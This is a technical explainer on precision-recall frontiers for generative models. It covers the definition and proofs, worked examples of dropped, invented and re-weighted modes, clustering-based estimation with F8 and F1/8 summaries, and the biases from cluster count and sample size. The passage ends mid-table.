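# Precision-Recall Frontiers for Generative Models: How They Are Estimated and Where the Estimates Fail

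## What the precision-recall frontier is

The precision-recall frontier is a curve that compares the probability distribution of real data, P, with that of a generative model's samples, Q. A generative model learns from examples, such as photographs, and makes new samples that should look as if they came from the same source. Its samples may be bad, or each may be fine while the whole set leaves out part of what the examples contained. The frontier separates these failures by plotting precision, the share of the model's output that has a counterpart in the data, against recall, the share of the data that has a counterpart in the model's output. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) proposed the curve in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, when the common metrics for generative models all gave a single number.

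### Two digit generators with the same score

Sajjadi and colleagues' clearest example is a pair of models trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network turns random numbers into images while a second learns to tell those images from real ones. Both have a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 49, where lower is better, so the score does not separate them. Yet the first model generates some of the ten digits well and mostly omits the others, while the second produces all ten badly. Sajjadi and colleagues confirmed this with a separate digit classifier. Its labels were concentrated on a subset of the digits for the first model and spread more evenly for the second, and its average confidence was 96.7% on the first model's output and 88.6% on the second's.

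A mode is a region where a distribution concentrates its probability. In MNIST, each digit forms at least one mode. A model drops a mode when it produces no samples, or almost none, from that region, as the first MNIST model does with several digits. Mode re-weighting is a milder fault in which the model produces every kind of sample in the data, but in the wrong proportions.

FID hides the difference because of how it works. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it for images. The calculation starts by passing every image through Inception-v3, a network that other researchers had already trained to recognise objects in photographs, and recording the values in its last pooling layer. That list of values is the image's embedding, and the space of all such lists is the feature space. In the version that Sajjadi and colleagues use, it has 2,048 dimensions. The detour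 is worthwhile because pixels are a poor guide to likeness: two pictures of the same dog can differ at every pixel and still have similar embeddings. FID then takes the mean m and covariance C of the embeddings of 50,000 generated images, and the mean m_w and covariance C_w of the embeddings of the real ones, treats both clouds as Gaussian, and computes

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½).

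The score stays the same if the real and generated images are swapped. A model that misses a tenth of the data can therefore get the same score as one that generates some images unlike the real ones, and the score alone can't be used to tell which fault a model has.

The 2018 complaint still applies. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) calls FID arguably the most widely used metric, and *CADMA* (2026) treats it as the dominant benchmark in image generation. Both point out that a better FID does not show whether samples became more realistic, more varied, or both. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) lists this merging of realism and variety as a structural limit of FID, along with its reliance on a Gaussian approximation. A newer problem is that, according to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), the best image generators now score better on FID than real validation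 images do, although people can still distinguish their output from photographs.

Users of generative models often trade variety for quality on purpose, which makes a score that separates the two all the more useful. The classic device is truncation. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained a GAN on ordinary random inputs and then, at sampling time, redrew every input value whose magnitude exceeded a threshold. Individual images got better and the set as a whole got more uniform. As they lowered the threshold, FID first improved moderately and then worsened sharply, since it rewards quality but also punishes missing variety. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) gives a smoother version, which acts on an internal vector w that the generator computes from its random input:

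w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w̄ is the average of w. At ψ = 1 nothing changes. At ψ = 0 every input collapses to the average, and a face generator then returns a single "mean" face.

In diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, the counterpart to truncation is classifier-free guidance, a setting that makes the image follow the text prompt more closely. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) notes that truncation and guidance affect the metrics in similar ways. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) explains that guidance sharpens the distribution around its dominant modes and suppresses the thinly populated ones. In the experiments in *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), recall falls as the guidance weight rises from 3.5 to 7.5.

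### The definition

The 2018 definition rests on a part that P and Q share. Suppose there is a probability distribution μ such that

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q,

where ν_P and ν_Q are also probability distributions. Then Q has precision α at recall β with respect to P. The shared part μ makes up a fraction β of the data and a fraction α of the model's output. What remains of the data, ν_P, is what the model missed, and what remains of the output, ν_Q, is what the data do not account for. Both α and β lie above 0 and at most at 1, and the pair (0, 0) belongs to the set by convention.

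One pair of numbers, (α, β), is enough when P and Q have the same shape on their common support S, the region where both have some probability, and differ only in how much of their mass lies there. In that case μ is the shared shape, α is the fraction of Q inside S, and β is the fraction of P inside S.

Trouble starts when the shapes inside S differ. Let the data consist of ones and sevens in equal numbers, P = (0.5, 0.5), and let the model produce 80% ones and 20% sevens, Q = (0.8, 0.2). Nothing is missing outright and nothing is foreign. One can describe the mismatch as too many ones. In that case μ = P, all of the data count as covered, and the output splits into

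Q = 0.4 · (0.5, 0.5) + 0.6 · (1, 0),

which gives recall 1 and precision 0.4. Or one can describe it as too few sevens. Then μ = Q, all of the output counts as legitimate, and the data split into

P = 0.625 · (0.8, 0.2) + 0.375 · (0, 1),

which gives precision 1 and recall 0.625. Both accounts are correct, and so are many in between. Sajjadi and colleagues decline to pick one. They keep every pair (α, β) for which some suitable μ exists, and the upper-right edge of that set is the frontier.

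### The formulas and why they trace the frontier

Checking every conceivable μ would be hopeless, but there is no need to. For distributions over a finite set of outcomes ω, and for any λ > 0, let

α(λ) = Σ min(λP(ω), Q(ω)) and β(λ) = Σ min(P(ω), Q(ω)/λ) = α(λ)/λ.

As λ runs from 0 to infinity, these pairs trace the frontier. λ sets the weight of the data relative to the model's output. With λ = 10, an outcome with 3% of the data can justify up to 30% of the output. With λ = 1/10, an outcome with 3% of the output can cover up to 30% of the data.

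The proof takes a few lines. The version here follows Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019), in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*, who shortened the original definition. The leftover distributions ν_P and ν_Q can absorb anything that is not negative, so a pair (α, β) is attainable exactly when some μ satisfies

βμ(ω) ≤ P(ω) and αμ(ω) ≤ Q(ω) for every ω.

Let λ = α/β. Dividing the second inequality by λ gives βμ(ω) ≤ Q(ω)/λ, which combines with the first to give βμ(ω) ≤ min(P(ω), Q(ω)/λ). Summing over all outcomes turns the left side into β, since μ sums to 1, and the right side into β(λ). So β ≤ β(λ), and multiplying by λ gives α ≤ α(λ). Therefore no attainable pair with this ratio lies farther from the origin than (α(λ), β(λ)).

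When β(λ) > 0, the distribution μ(ω) = min(P(ω), Q(ω)/λ)/β(λ), which is non-negative and sums to 1, reaches the bound. Here β(λ)μ(ω) is at most P(ω), and α(λ)μ(ω) = min(λP(ω), Q(ω)) is at most Q(ω), so the pair (α(λ), β(λ)) is attainable. If β(λ) = 0, then P and Q share no outcome and the set contains only the origin. Each λ corresponds to a ray α = λβ from the origin. The attainable pairs on that ray form a segment, and the formulas give its far end.

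To plot the curve, Sajjadi and colleagues space the rays at equal angles, with λ = tan(iπ/(2(m + 1))) for i = 1, …, m, so that the precision end and the recall end get the same number of points. Simon and colleagues showed that the same formulas hold for continuous distributions, with an integral in place of the sum.

Notation varies between papers. Sajjadi and colleagues write the attainable set as PRD(Q, P), with the model first, while Simon and colleagues write the same set as PRD(P, Q). *Precision-Recall Divergence Optimization for Generative Modeling with GANs and Normalizing Flows* (Verine, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) prints the mixture equations with α and β exchanged, although its formula for α(λ) agrees with the one above.

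### The two ends, the mirror image and the middle

When λ is very large, even a small probability under the real data is enough to count all the output at that point, so α(λ) approaches Q(supp P), the share of the output that falls within the support of P, where the real data have nonzero probability. This limit is the extreme precision, the largest precision at any recall. When λ is very small, β(λ) approaches P(supp Q), the share of the real data that falls within the support of Q. This limit is the extreme recall. Most later metrics estimate only these two values.

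Extreme precision and recall are coarse because they ignore how much probability each distribution puts where. Both equal 1 for any two Gaussians, however far apart their centres lie. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which P is white noise over images and Q is a picture of a dog with a tiny amount of noise added. The white noise has a vanishingly small but positive density around the dog picture, so extreme precision is 1, even though nobody would accept dog pictures as samples of white noise.

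The usual formula fails when no noise is added to the dog picture. The picture lies in the support of P, so Q(supp P) = 1, but P gives any single picture probability zero, so the two distributions share no mass and the whole frontier sits at the origin. Sykes and colleagues correct the formula by replacing the support of P with a co-support, roughly the region where the two distributions agree about which sets have probability zero. They still do not think the extremes are worth estimating and recommend the full curve instead. On a finite set of outcomes, the simple formula is exact but still insensitive to amounts.

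Swapping P and Q swaps precision and recall. A pair (α, β) is attainable for model Q against data P exactly when (β, α) is attainable for model P against data Q, so the swap reflects the frontier across the diagonal. The swap leaves FID unchanged, which accounts for the difference between the two tools on the MNIST generators.

The frontier meets the diagonal at λ = 1, where precision and recall are equal. There

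α(1) = β(1) = Σ min(P(ω), Q(ω)) = 1 − TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(ω) − Q(ω)|, or equivalently the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. The identity follows from min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|)/2, and the same step at other values of λ gives the general form that Sykes and colleagues use,

α(λ) = (λ + 1)/2 − ½ Σ |λP(ω) − Q(ω)|.

So total variation gives one point of the frontier, and the other points come from making the same comparison after scaling P up or down. Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, define total variation without the factor ½, so their formula for that point is 1 minus half the distance.

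Verine and colleagues extend the link to f-divergences, a family of dissimilarity measures built from the ratio of two densities that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each λ has its own f-divergence, and minimising that divergence is the same as maximising α(λ). Conversely, every f-divergence is a weighted sum of these divergences over all λ, so it amounts to an average of the frontier with weights fixed in advance. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q the weight is 1/λ², and for the reverse direction it is 1/λ. The first puts relatively more weight on small λ, the recall end, which fits the common observation that models trained on it spread out to cover all the data while models trained on the reverse settle on a few modes.

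### An example with four outcomes

Let the data and the model's output fall into four bins:

P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and Q = (0.6, 0.1, 0, 0.3).

The model produces nothing in the third bin, which holds 20% of the data. It puts 30% of its output in the fourth bin, which holds no data. Both distributions have mass in the first two bins, but in different proportions.

The third and fourth bins contribute nothing to the sum, since one of the two probabilities is zero. That leaves

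α(λ) = min(0.5λ, 0.6) + min(0.3λ, 0.1).

The curve's two corners are at λ = 1/3, where 0.3λ reaches 0.1 and the second term stops growing, and at λ = 1.2, where 0.5λ reaches 0.6 and the first term stops growing.

| λ | Precision α(λ) | Recall β(λ) | Place on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.80 | on the vertical edge |
| 1/3 | 0.267 | 0.80 | lower corner |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.70 | between the corners |
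| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | on the diagonal |
| 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.583 | upper corner |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | on the horizontal edge |

With recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical, the curve rises straight from (0.8, 0) to the lower corner at (0.8, 0.267). It then bends up and to the left to the upper corner at (0.583, 0.7) and runs level to the vertical axis. Extreme recall is 0.8, the share of the data that falls in bins the model reaches. Extreme precision is 0.7, the share of the model's output that falls in bins containing data.

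On the diagonal, precision and recall both equal 1 minus the total variation distance. The absolute differences between the bins are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and half their sum is 0.4, so precision and recall are both 0.6. The shared part at this point is min(P, Q) = (0.5, 0.1, 0, 0), rescaled to sum to 1. Subtracting the unscaled min(P, Q) from the data distribution P leaves (0, 0.2, 0.2, 0), which is the 40% of the data that the model misses. Subtracting it from the model's output distribution Q leaves (0.1, 0, 0, 0.3), which is the 40% of the output that the data doesn't justify.

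At the corner λ = 1/3, μ is P restricted to the first two bins, (0.625, 0.375), so all the reachable data count as covered and the model's shortage in the second bin counts entirely as lost precision. At the corner λ = 1.2, μ is Q restricted to the same bins, (0.857, 0.143), and the shortage counts entirely as lost recall. These corners correspond to the earlier descriptions "too many ones" and "too few sevens", respectively.

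Between the corners, α = 0.5λ + 0.1 and β = 0.5 + 0.1/λ, so (α − 0.1)(β − 0.5) = 0.05, which is a piece of a hyperbola that curves towards the origin. Siry and colleagues point out that the frontier is not convex in general. Here, a straight line between the two corners gives a precision of 0.483 at a recall of 0.692, but the true precision is 0.361. Anyone who computes only a few λ values and connects the points with straight lines will therefore make the model look better than it is.

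Simon and colleagues define a pair as belonging to the frontier if no attainable pair has both higher precision and higher recall. The frontier therefore includes the vertical and horizontal edges, where one value can be raised without lowering the other. At (0.8, 0.1), for example, precision could be raised without giving up any recall, but no attainable pair improves on both.

### How it differs from a classifier's precision-recall curve

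The terms precision and recall come from classification. A spam filter, for example, scores each message and flags those above a threshold. Its precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, and its recall is the share of spam that it flags. Each threshold produces a different filter, which corresponds to a point on the precision-recall curve, and the user picks the one that suits them.

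The points of the frontier all describe one fixed model, so changing λ does not improve the images it generates. The discussion of two MNIST generators by Sajjadi and colleagues can mislead on this point. The two frontiers cross near a recall of 0.6, and they write that the first model has higher precision for a desired recall below this level, and the second has higher precision above it. The comparison is sound, but "desired" refers to which kind of fault the reader minds more. The first model omits digits regardless of the desired recall. Elsewhere in the same paper, they state that the trade-offs do not constitute different models.

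Truncation, by contrast, does offer a choice of settings. Brock and colleagues varied the truncation threshold and obtained a curve of variety against fidelity, which they likened to a precision-recall curve. Each point on that curve is a usable generator with an entire precision-recall frontier of its own.

Siry and colleagues warn that the frontier also differs from the ordinary precision-recall curve of a classifier trained to separate real samples from generated ones. This is true even for the best possible classifier, although the frontier's points are weighted sums of that classifier's two error rates.

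### The shapes of dropping, inventing and re-weighting

For a perfect model, the attainable set is the whole unit square, and the frontier runs along its top and right sides. Each fault removes a different part of the square.

If a model drops a mode and is otherwise faithful, the attainable set loses a strip on the right, where recall is high. With P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (1, 0), the set is a rectangle in which precision reaches 1 but recall is at most 0.5. A model that adds a mode absent from P loses the top strip instead, where precision is high. For example, P = (1, 0) and Q = (0.5, 0.5) give full recall and a precision of at most 0.5. Total variation is 0.5 in both cases, and both frontiers cross the diagonal at the same point, so that point alone can't distinguish the two failures.

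Labelled photographs allow the same comparison with real data. Sajjadi and colleagues took five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, as the reference, and used the first q classes in place of a model's output. Simon and colleagues worked out the ideal frontiers. When q is below 5, the frontier is a rectangle with full precision and a recall of q/5, so four classes give a recall of 0.8. When q is above 5, it is a rectangle with full recall and a precision of 5/q, so six classes give a precision of 0.83. The four-class and six-class sets had similar FIDs.

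Re-weighting leaves the maximum precision and maximum recall at 1, but the frontier no longer reaches both at once. In the example of ones and sevens, the frontier keeps full recall up to a precision of 0.4 and full precision up to a recall of 0.625. Between those points it curves inward, and precision and recall are both 0.7 where it crosses the diagonal. Siry and colleagues plot a continuous case in which P and Q have two bumps at the same locations but with different weights, and one bump is wider in Q. The frontier has the same shape, with full recall up to a precision of about 0.4.

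The difference between re-weighting a mode and dropping it is a matter of degree, and the curve reflects this. Let P = (0.5, 0.5) again, and let the model produce the second kind of sample once in a thousand, so Q = (0.999, 0.001). Extreme recall is 1, against 0.5 for a model that never produces that kind. But full recall holds only up to a precision of 0.002. At a precision of 0.1, recall has fallen to 0.505, and from there on the curve is almost indistinguishable from that of complete dropping. The curve therefore shows that the model has, for any practical purpose, dropped the mode, even though its extreme recall is perfect.

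Actual models combine these faults, as the four-bin example does. The model drops the third bin, which lowers its maximum recall by 0.2 to 0.8, and puts mass in a fourth bin that the data lacks, which lowers its maximum precision by 0.3 to 0.7. The frontier falls inside the corner at (0.8, 0.7) because the relative proportions of the first two bins differ between the model and the data. If they matched, the frontier would be a rectangle with that corner.

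Images do not come sorted into bins with known probabilities, and the formulas fail when applied directly to pixels. Even the best generators of 2019 left small artefacts such as blur or structured noise. Simon and colleagues argue that these are enough to make the real and generated distributions share no mass in pixel space, which would shrink every frontier to the origin. They therefore call the embedding a "necessary evil". The choice of embedding affects what precision measures. To evaluate face generators, they chose a network trained to recognise faces, partly because it is less sensitive to unrealistic backgrounds. A generator that produces convincing faces against unrealistic backgrounds can therefore have high precision under their embedding and lower precision under another.

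## Estimating the frontier by clustering samples

The formulas for α(λ) and β(λ) use the probability of every outcome under P and Q, but anyone evaluating an image generator has only two sets of images. Assigning probability 1/N to each of N real images, and the same to each of N generated images, doesn't work. P and Q are continuous, so a generated image almost never exactly matches a real one. Every term min(λP(ω), Q(ω)) is then zero, and the frontier shrinks to the origin. Even a perfect model would score zero, because two sets of photographs drawn from the same source would almost never share an image either.

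The samples therefore have to go into bins, and Sajjadi and colleagues cluster the samples to form a small number of bins. A regular grid would not work, because splitting each of the 2,048 feature dimensions just once gives 2^2048 cells, nearly all of them empty. Sajjadi and colleagues call estimating the two densities first extremely challenging in spaces of this size.

### The procedure

**The real and generated sets should contain equal numbers of samples.** In the instructions released with their code, Sajjadi and colleagues tell users to generate as many images from each model as there are in the test set. The script that does the calculation, *prd_score.py* (Lee, 2018), stops with an error if the two sets differ in size because, according to the file, unequal sets bias the clustering towards the larger one. Users can turn off the check with `enforce_balance=False`, which the file marks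 as not recommended.

With the check off, the code still divides each set's counts by that set's own total, so using 50,000 real images and 10,000 generated ones does not make the real bars taller. But the imbalance does affect where the clusters lie. Five-sixths of the points would be real, so the clusters would mostly reflect structure in the real data and capture little of the structure in the generated set. Discarding real images at random until the sets are the same size avoids this.

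The method embeds both the real and generated samples before clustering them. Sajjadi's script `prd_from_image_folders.py` uses Inception's last pooling layer, Pool3, as FID does. Clustering depends entirely on distances, so the embedding determines which images count as similar. The rest of the procedure works with any embedding in which distance reflects similarity, including embeddings of text.

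Sajjadi and colleagues pool the real and generated embeddings and cluster them using mini-batch k-means with k = 20. K-means searches for k centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. The mini-batch version updates the centres from small random subsets, which saves time on large sets.

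Pooling the real and generated images before clustering means that a large enough group of generated images unlike any real ones can form a cluster with few or no real images in it. If the real images alone determined the centres, every cluster would contain real images, and each generated image would be assigned to the nearest cluster however different it was. Extreme precision would then be 1 for any model.

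The script clusters each model separately with the real set, so two models get different bins even when the real images are the same. One reviewer of the paper by Sajjadi and colleagues asked whether a comparison of several models should pool all their samples first. That would give common bins, but each model's score would then depend on which other models were included. Two reviewers also asked how the number of clusters, k, affects the results. The published paper uses k = 20 without deriving it. The next section covers errors from the number of clusters and samples.

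**Turn the counts into histograms.** If cluster j contains r_j of the N real samples and g_j of the N generated ones, the estimated probabilities are

P̂(j) = r_j/N and Q̂(j) = g_j/N.

Suppose 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images are grouped into four clusters. The clusters contain 5,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 0 real images, and 6,000, 1,000, 0 and 3,000 generated ones, respectively. These histograms are the same as those in the four-outcome example of the previous section, so the frontier is also the same. Clustering discards differences within a cluster, so a blurred shoe that lands among sharp shoes counts as a match.

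Lee's code evaluates α and β over a grid of λ values, set by default at 1,001 equally spaced angles. Unlike the grid in the 2018 paper, this one reaches almost to both axes, with λ running from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Its two end points therefore give the extreme recall and extreme precision of the histograms. These end values are fragile because a single real image in a cluster makes every generated image there count towards extreme precision.

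K-means starts from random centres, so different runs can produce different clusterings. The code therefore tries ten sets of starting centres for each clustering (`n_init=10`), repeats the whole clustering ten times, and averages precision and recall at each λ. For a given λ, all ten pairs lie on the ray α = λβ, so their average is the point on that ray at their mean distance from the origin.

Averaging the ten runs reduces the effect of where the cluster boundaries happened to fall. All ten runs use the same images, so close agreement between them is not evidence that a new sample would give the same curve. The code returns only the mean, although one of the reviewers also asked to see the variation between runs.

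### F8 and F1/8

Sajjadi and colleagues wanted to compare 800 models, which is too many curves to read. They reduced each curve to two numbers with the F-score, a weighted harmonic mean that is standard in classification. Writing b for the weight, since β already stands for recall,

F_b = (1 + b²)αβ / (b²α + β).

With b = 8, recall gets 64 times the weight of precision, and with b = 1/8 precision gets 64 times the weight of recall. The code computes the score at every point of the averaged curve and keeps the maximum, so F8 summarises the recall end and F1/8 the precision end. The more familiar F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it can't distinguish a model that drops modes from one that adds spurious ones. The value 8 was chosen for a practical reason, because it was found to show clearly whether a model favoured precision or recall.

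In the four-outcome example, F8 reaches its maximum at the lower corner, where precision is 0.267 and recall is 0.8:

F8 = 65 × 0.267 × 0.8 / (64 × 0.267 + 0.8) = 0.776.

F1/8 reaches its maximum of 0.698 at the upper corner. Both are close to the extreme values of 0.8 and 0.7. The table adds three cases from the previous section, in which the data are split equally between two kinds.

| Model | Extreme recall | F8 | Extreme precision | F1/8 | Precision = recall at λ = 1 |
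|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-outcome example | 0.8 | 0.776 | 0.7 | 0.698 | 0.6 |
| 80% one kind, 20% the other | 1 | 0.977 | 1 | 0.991 | 0.7 |
| Second kind once in a thousand | 1 | 0.504 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.501 |
| Second kind never | 0.5 | 0.504 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.5 |

In the last two rows, F8 is the same to three decimals for both models, while their extreme recalls are 1 and 0.5. This insensitivity to thin tails is the main advantage of F8. *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (Sykes, Simon and Rabin, 2024) points it out, but the 2018 paper did not discuss it.

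They also point out that each score depends on only one point of the curve, so the rest can change a great deal without affecting it. The model with an 80/20 split scores close to 1 on both measures, although its precision and recall are only 0.7 at the diagonal. F8 and F1/8 therefore detect dropped and invented modes well but re-weighted ones poorly.

Sykes and colleagues suggest instead using the point where the curve meets the ray from the origin that halves the area under it. For the 80/20 model, that point has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.68, which reflects the fault much better. They left the empirical comparison of the two summaries to future work.

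### Which number is which

Swapping P and Q swaps precision and recall, so a small error in notation or code can turn one into the other. Sykes and colleagues attribute F_b to the 2018 paper, but their formula attaches b² to precision, so their F8 measures precision and their F1/8 measures recall. The discussion below uses the 2018 convention, in which F8 stands for recall and F1/8 for precision.

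The function `compute_prd_from_embedding` expects the generated features first and the real ones second, and the usage example in Lee's file follows that order. The manual example in the instructions released by Sajjadi and colleagues reverses it, so anyone who copies that example gets the curve reflected across the diagonal. No error message appears because the two sets are the same size. Sajjadi's script for image folders is unaffected because it passes its inputs by name.

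A later library for evaluating generative models, torch-fidelity, also returned precision and recall swapped. According to the *Miscellaneous* page of its documentation, the error was in version 0.4.0-beta but not in any version released through the usual package installer.

A case with a known answer exposes the error. One of the tests in *prd_score_test.py* (Lee, 2018) puts all of the model's mass in one of two bins that are equally common in the reference distribution, and checks that maximum precision is 1 and maximum recall is 0.5. A user can run a similar check on labelled images by treating half the classes as the model's output and confirming that recall falls rather than precision.

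### The experiments of 2018

Sajjadi and colleagues began with tests of that kind, including the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier. They used test-set images as the reference and training-set images in place of a model's output. The clustered curves showed lower recall when classes were missing and lower precision when there were extra classes, as they should. FID was lowest at five classes. The Inception Score, an older measure that uses a classifier's labels and makes no comparison with real data, generally kept rising as the number of classes grew. They ran the same test on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

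When Simon and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test, the clustered curves behaved as intended but were slightly less accurate than those from their own method near the corners of the ideal rectangles. The test is a fair check that the estimator detects missing and foreign classes, but it can't show whether it detects bad images, because every image in the test is a real photograph.

The text experiment used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by topic. Sajjadi and colleagues took the unique sentences from five topics and used a recurrent network that reads in both directions to embed each sentence as a vector of 4,096 numbers. The reference set contained all five topics, and the comparison sets contained one to five. Recall rose with the number of topics. The experiment did not test precision, because no comparison set contained a topic missing from the reference set.

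The next tests used trained generators, including the two MNIST models with the same FID described earlier. A similar pair, trained on a collection of celebrity face photographs called CelebA, had FIDs of 65 and 62. The first model made reasonable faces but too many dark images, while the second made more varied images with more artefacts. Their frontiers showed higher precision for the first model and higher recall for the second.

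Two other MNIST models had collapsed to producing only ones. A digit classifier gave the same result for both, but the frontier showed slightly higher recall for the model whose ones were sometimes tilted. So clustering can detect variety within a class, which label counts miss.

The largest experiment covered 100 hyperparameter settings for each of seven types of GAN and for the variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them. Researchers had long said that GANs make sharp images but drop modes, while VAEs make blurry images but cover more of the data. On Fashion-MNIST, the VAEs did generally have lower precision, higher recall or both. Sajjadi and colleagues qualified this conclusion with "at least on this data set", and put the plots for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA in an appendix. They also showed samples from four models at the extremes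 of the plot, and these look consistent with the scores.

Across the MNIST models, F1/8 had a rank correlation of −0.83 with a measure of how uncertain a digit classifier's predictions were for individual images. The correlation is negative because uncertain predictions indicate low precision. F8 had a rank correlation of 0.89 with a measure of how evenly the predicted labels were spread over the digits. These correlations are strong for scores computed without labels, but the models ranged from good to completely collapsed, and separating those is easier than ranking two good models.

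Sajjadi and colleagues published the F scores only as scatter plots. Hoshen and Malik (2018) ran the released code and reported numerical scores in *Non-Adversarial Image Synthesis with Generative Latent Nearest Neighbors*. They compared their generator, GLANN, with an earlier method, GLO, which they sampled by fitting a Gaussian to its latent codes.

| Data set | GLANN, F8 | GLANN, F1/8 | GLO, F8 | GLO, F1/8 |
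|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.845 | 0.616 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.985 | 0.963 | 0.888 | 0.594 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.860 | 0.825 | 0.693 | 0.680 |
| CelebA | 0.574 | 0.681 | 0.509 | 0.404 |

On CelebA, Hoshen and Malik attribute GLANN's weaker result to checkerboard patterns in its images. This is a fault of quality, yet F8 is even lower than F1/8, probably because a pattern shared by the generated images shifts their embeddings and many of them form their own clusters. The clusters of real faces then contain too few generated samples, which lowers the estimated recall. A low F8 therefore doesn't prove that a model leaves out any kind of face.

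Apart from CelebA, the test datasets had few and fairly distinct classes, either ten kinds of digit, garment or object, or five topics of text. Twenty clusters are at least two per class on average, which is an easy setting for k-means. The images were small, and one reviewer called the experiments in the main text somewhat weak for relying on such simple pictures. None of the generators used truncation, which Brock and colleagues described later the same year. The clustering estimate can go badly wrong when samples are tightly packed, and the two models that produced only images of the digit 1 come closest to that case. But that test compared one collapsed model with another, with no known frontier to check either against.

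## Choosing the number of clusters and samples

Clustering replaces P and Q with two histograms, which causes two errors. Coarse clusters hide differences between the real and generated images, which makes the model look better than it is. Histograms counted from a finite sample also differ by chance, which makes the model look worse. Raising the number of clusters k reduces the error from coarseness but increases the error from chance. Raising the number of samples N reduces only the error from chance.

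### Coarse clusters raise the curve

Take two bins that hold p₁ and p₂ of the data and q₁ and q₂ of the model's output. Separately, they contribute

min(λp₁, q₁) + min(λp₂, q₂)

to α(λ). This sum can't exceed λp₁ + λp₂, because each term is at most its first argument. It can't exceed q₁ + q₂ either, because each term is at most its second. It is therefore no larger than min(λ(p₁ + p₂), q₁ + q₂), which is what the bins contribute after a merger. So merging bins never lowers α(λ), and it never lowers β(λ) = α(λ)/λ.

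Clustering merges all the points in each cluster, and the same argument works with integrals in place of sums. With unlimited samples, the clustered curve would therefore lie on or above the true frontier everywhere, for any choice of clusters. Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues (2020), in *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers*, state this result for a family of frontiers that has the 2018 frontier as a limiting case.

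How much the curve rises depends on which bins merge. In the four-outcome example, P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and Q = (0.6, 0.1, 0, 0.3). Merging the first two bins hides the difference in how P and Q weight them. Precision and recall at λ = 1 rise from 0.6 to 0.7, while extreme precision stays at 0.7 and extreme recall at 0.8. Merging the last two bins distorts the curve more, because a kind of image that the model never generates then shares a bin with a kind that only the model generates, and the two count as a match. Precision and recall at λ = 1 rise to 0.8, and extreme precision and extreme recall both rise to 1.

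Merging two bins leaves their total contribution unchanged if λP is at least as large as Q in both, or at most as large in both. For any single λ, two clusters would therefore be enough, provided that one contained every point where λP exceeds Q and the other contained the rest. K-means groups images by distance, without access to the ratio of P to Q, so the result is accurate only if images that are close together also have a similar ratio.

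### Sampling noise lowers the average curve

Now fix the clusters in advance and draw N real and N generated samples. The observed share P̂(j) of real samples in cluster j is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but on average it equals P(j), and the same goes for Q̂(j). The function min(λx, y) is concave, which means that its average over several points is at most its value at the average point. Jensen's inequality then gives

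E[Σ min(λP̂(j), Q̂(j))] ≤ Σ min(λP(j), Q(j)).

The average estimate is therefore too low, or at best correct. The underestimate comes only from clusters where λP(j) and Q(j) are close enough that sampling noise can change which one appears smaller. If λP(j) is far below Q(j), the minimum is λP̂(j) in almost every sample, and its average is correct. Noise therefore lowers the estimate more for a good model than for a bad one, because a good model's histogram is close to the data's in most clusters.

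The proof requires clusters that do not depend on the samples. K-means fits the clusters to the same images that are then counted, so the expected value of P̂(j) may differ from the true probability of cluster j, and the inequality holds only approximately. The case P = Q is an exception. The labels "real" and "generated" are then randomly shuffled across the pooled images, and k-means does not use them to form the clusters. The calculation below assumes P = Q, so it applies to both k-means and fixed clusters.

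### How large the noise is

Suppose the model is perfect, so P = Q, and each of the k clusters holds a share 1/k of both. The true value of α(1) is 1. The estimate is

α̂(1) = 1 − ½ Σ |P̂(j) − Q̂(j)|.

The number of real images in a cluster has mean N/k and variance (N/k)(1 − 1/k). The difference between the real and generated counts has mean zero and twice that variance. For a normal variable with mean zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or 0.798, times the standard deviation. Adding up the k clusters, halving and dividing by N gives

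E[α̂(1)] ≈ 1 − √((k − 1)/(πN)).

With 20 clusters and 10,000 samples per set, each cluster contains 500 images from each set on average. Each count has variance 475, so the difference between the two counts has variance 950 and standard deviation 30.8. The average absolute difference is 0.798 × 30.8 = 24.6 images per cluster, or 492 over all 20 clusters. Half of that is 246 images, or 0.025 of the sample, so a perfect model scores about 0.975.

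With 20 clusters and 1,000 samples per set, each cluster contains an average of 50 images from each set, and the two counts differ by 7.8 on average. Half the sum of these differences is 78 images out of 1,000, which lowers the score to about 0.92. With 1,000 clusters and 10,000 samples per set, each cluster contains an average of 10 images from each set, and the counts differ by 3.57 on average. Half the sum is then 1,783 images out of 10,000, which lowers the score to about 0.82.

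| Samples per set | 20 clusters | 100 clusters | 1,000 clusters |
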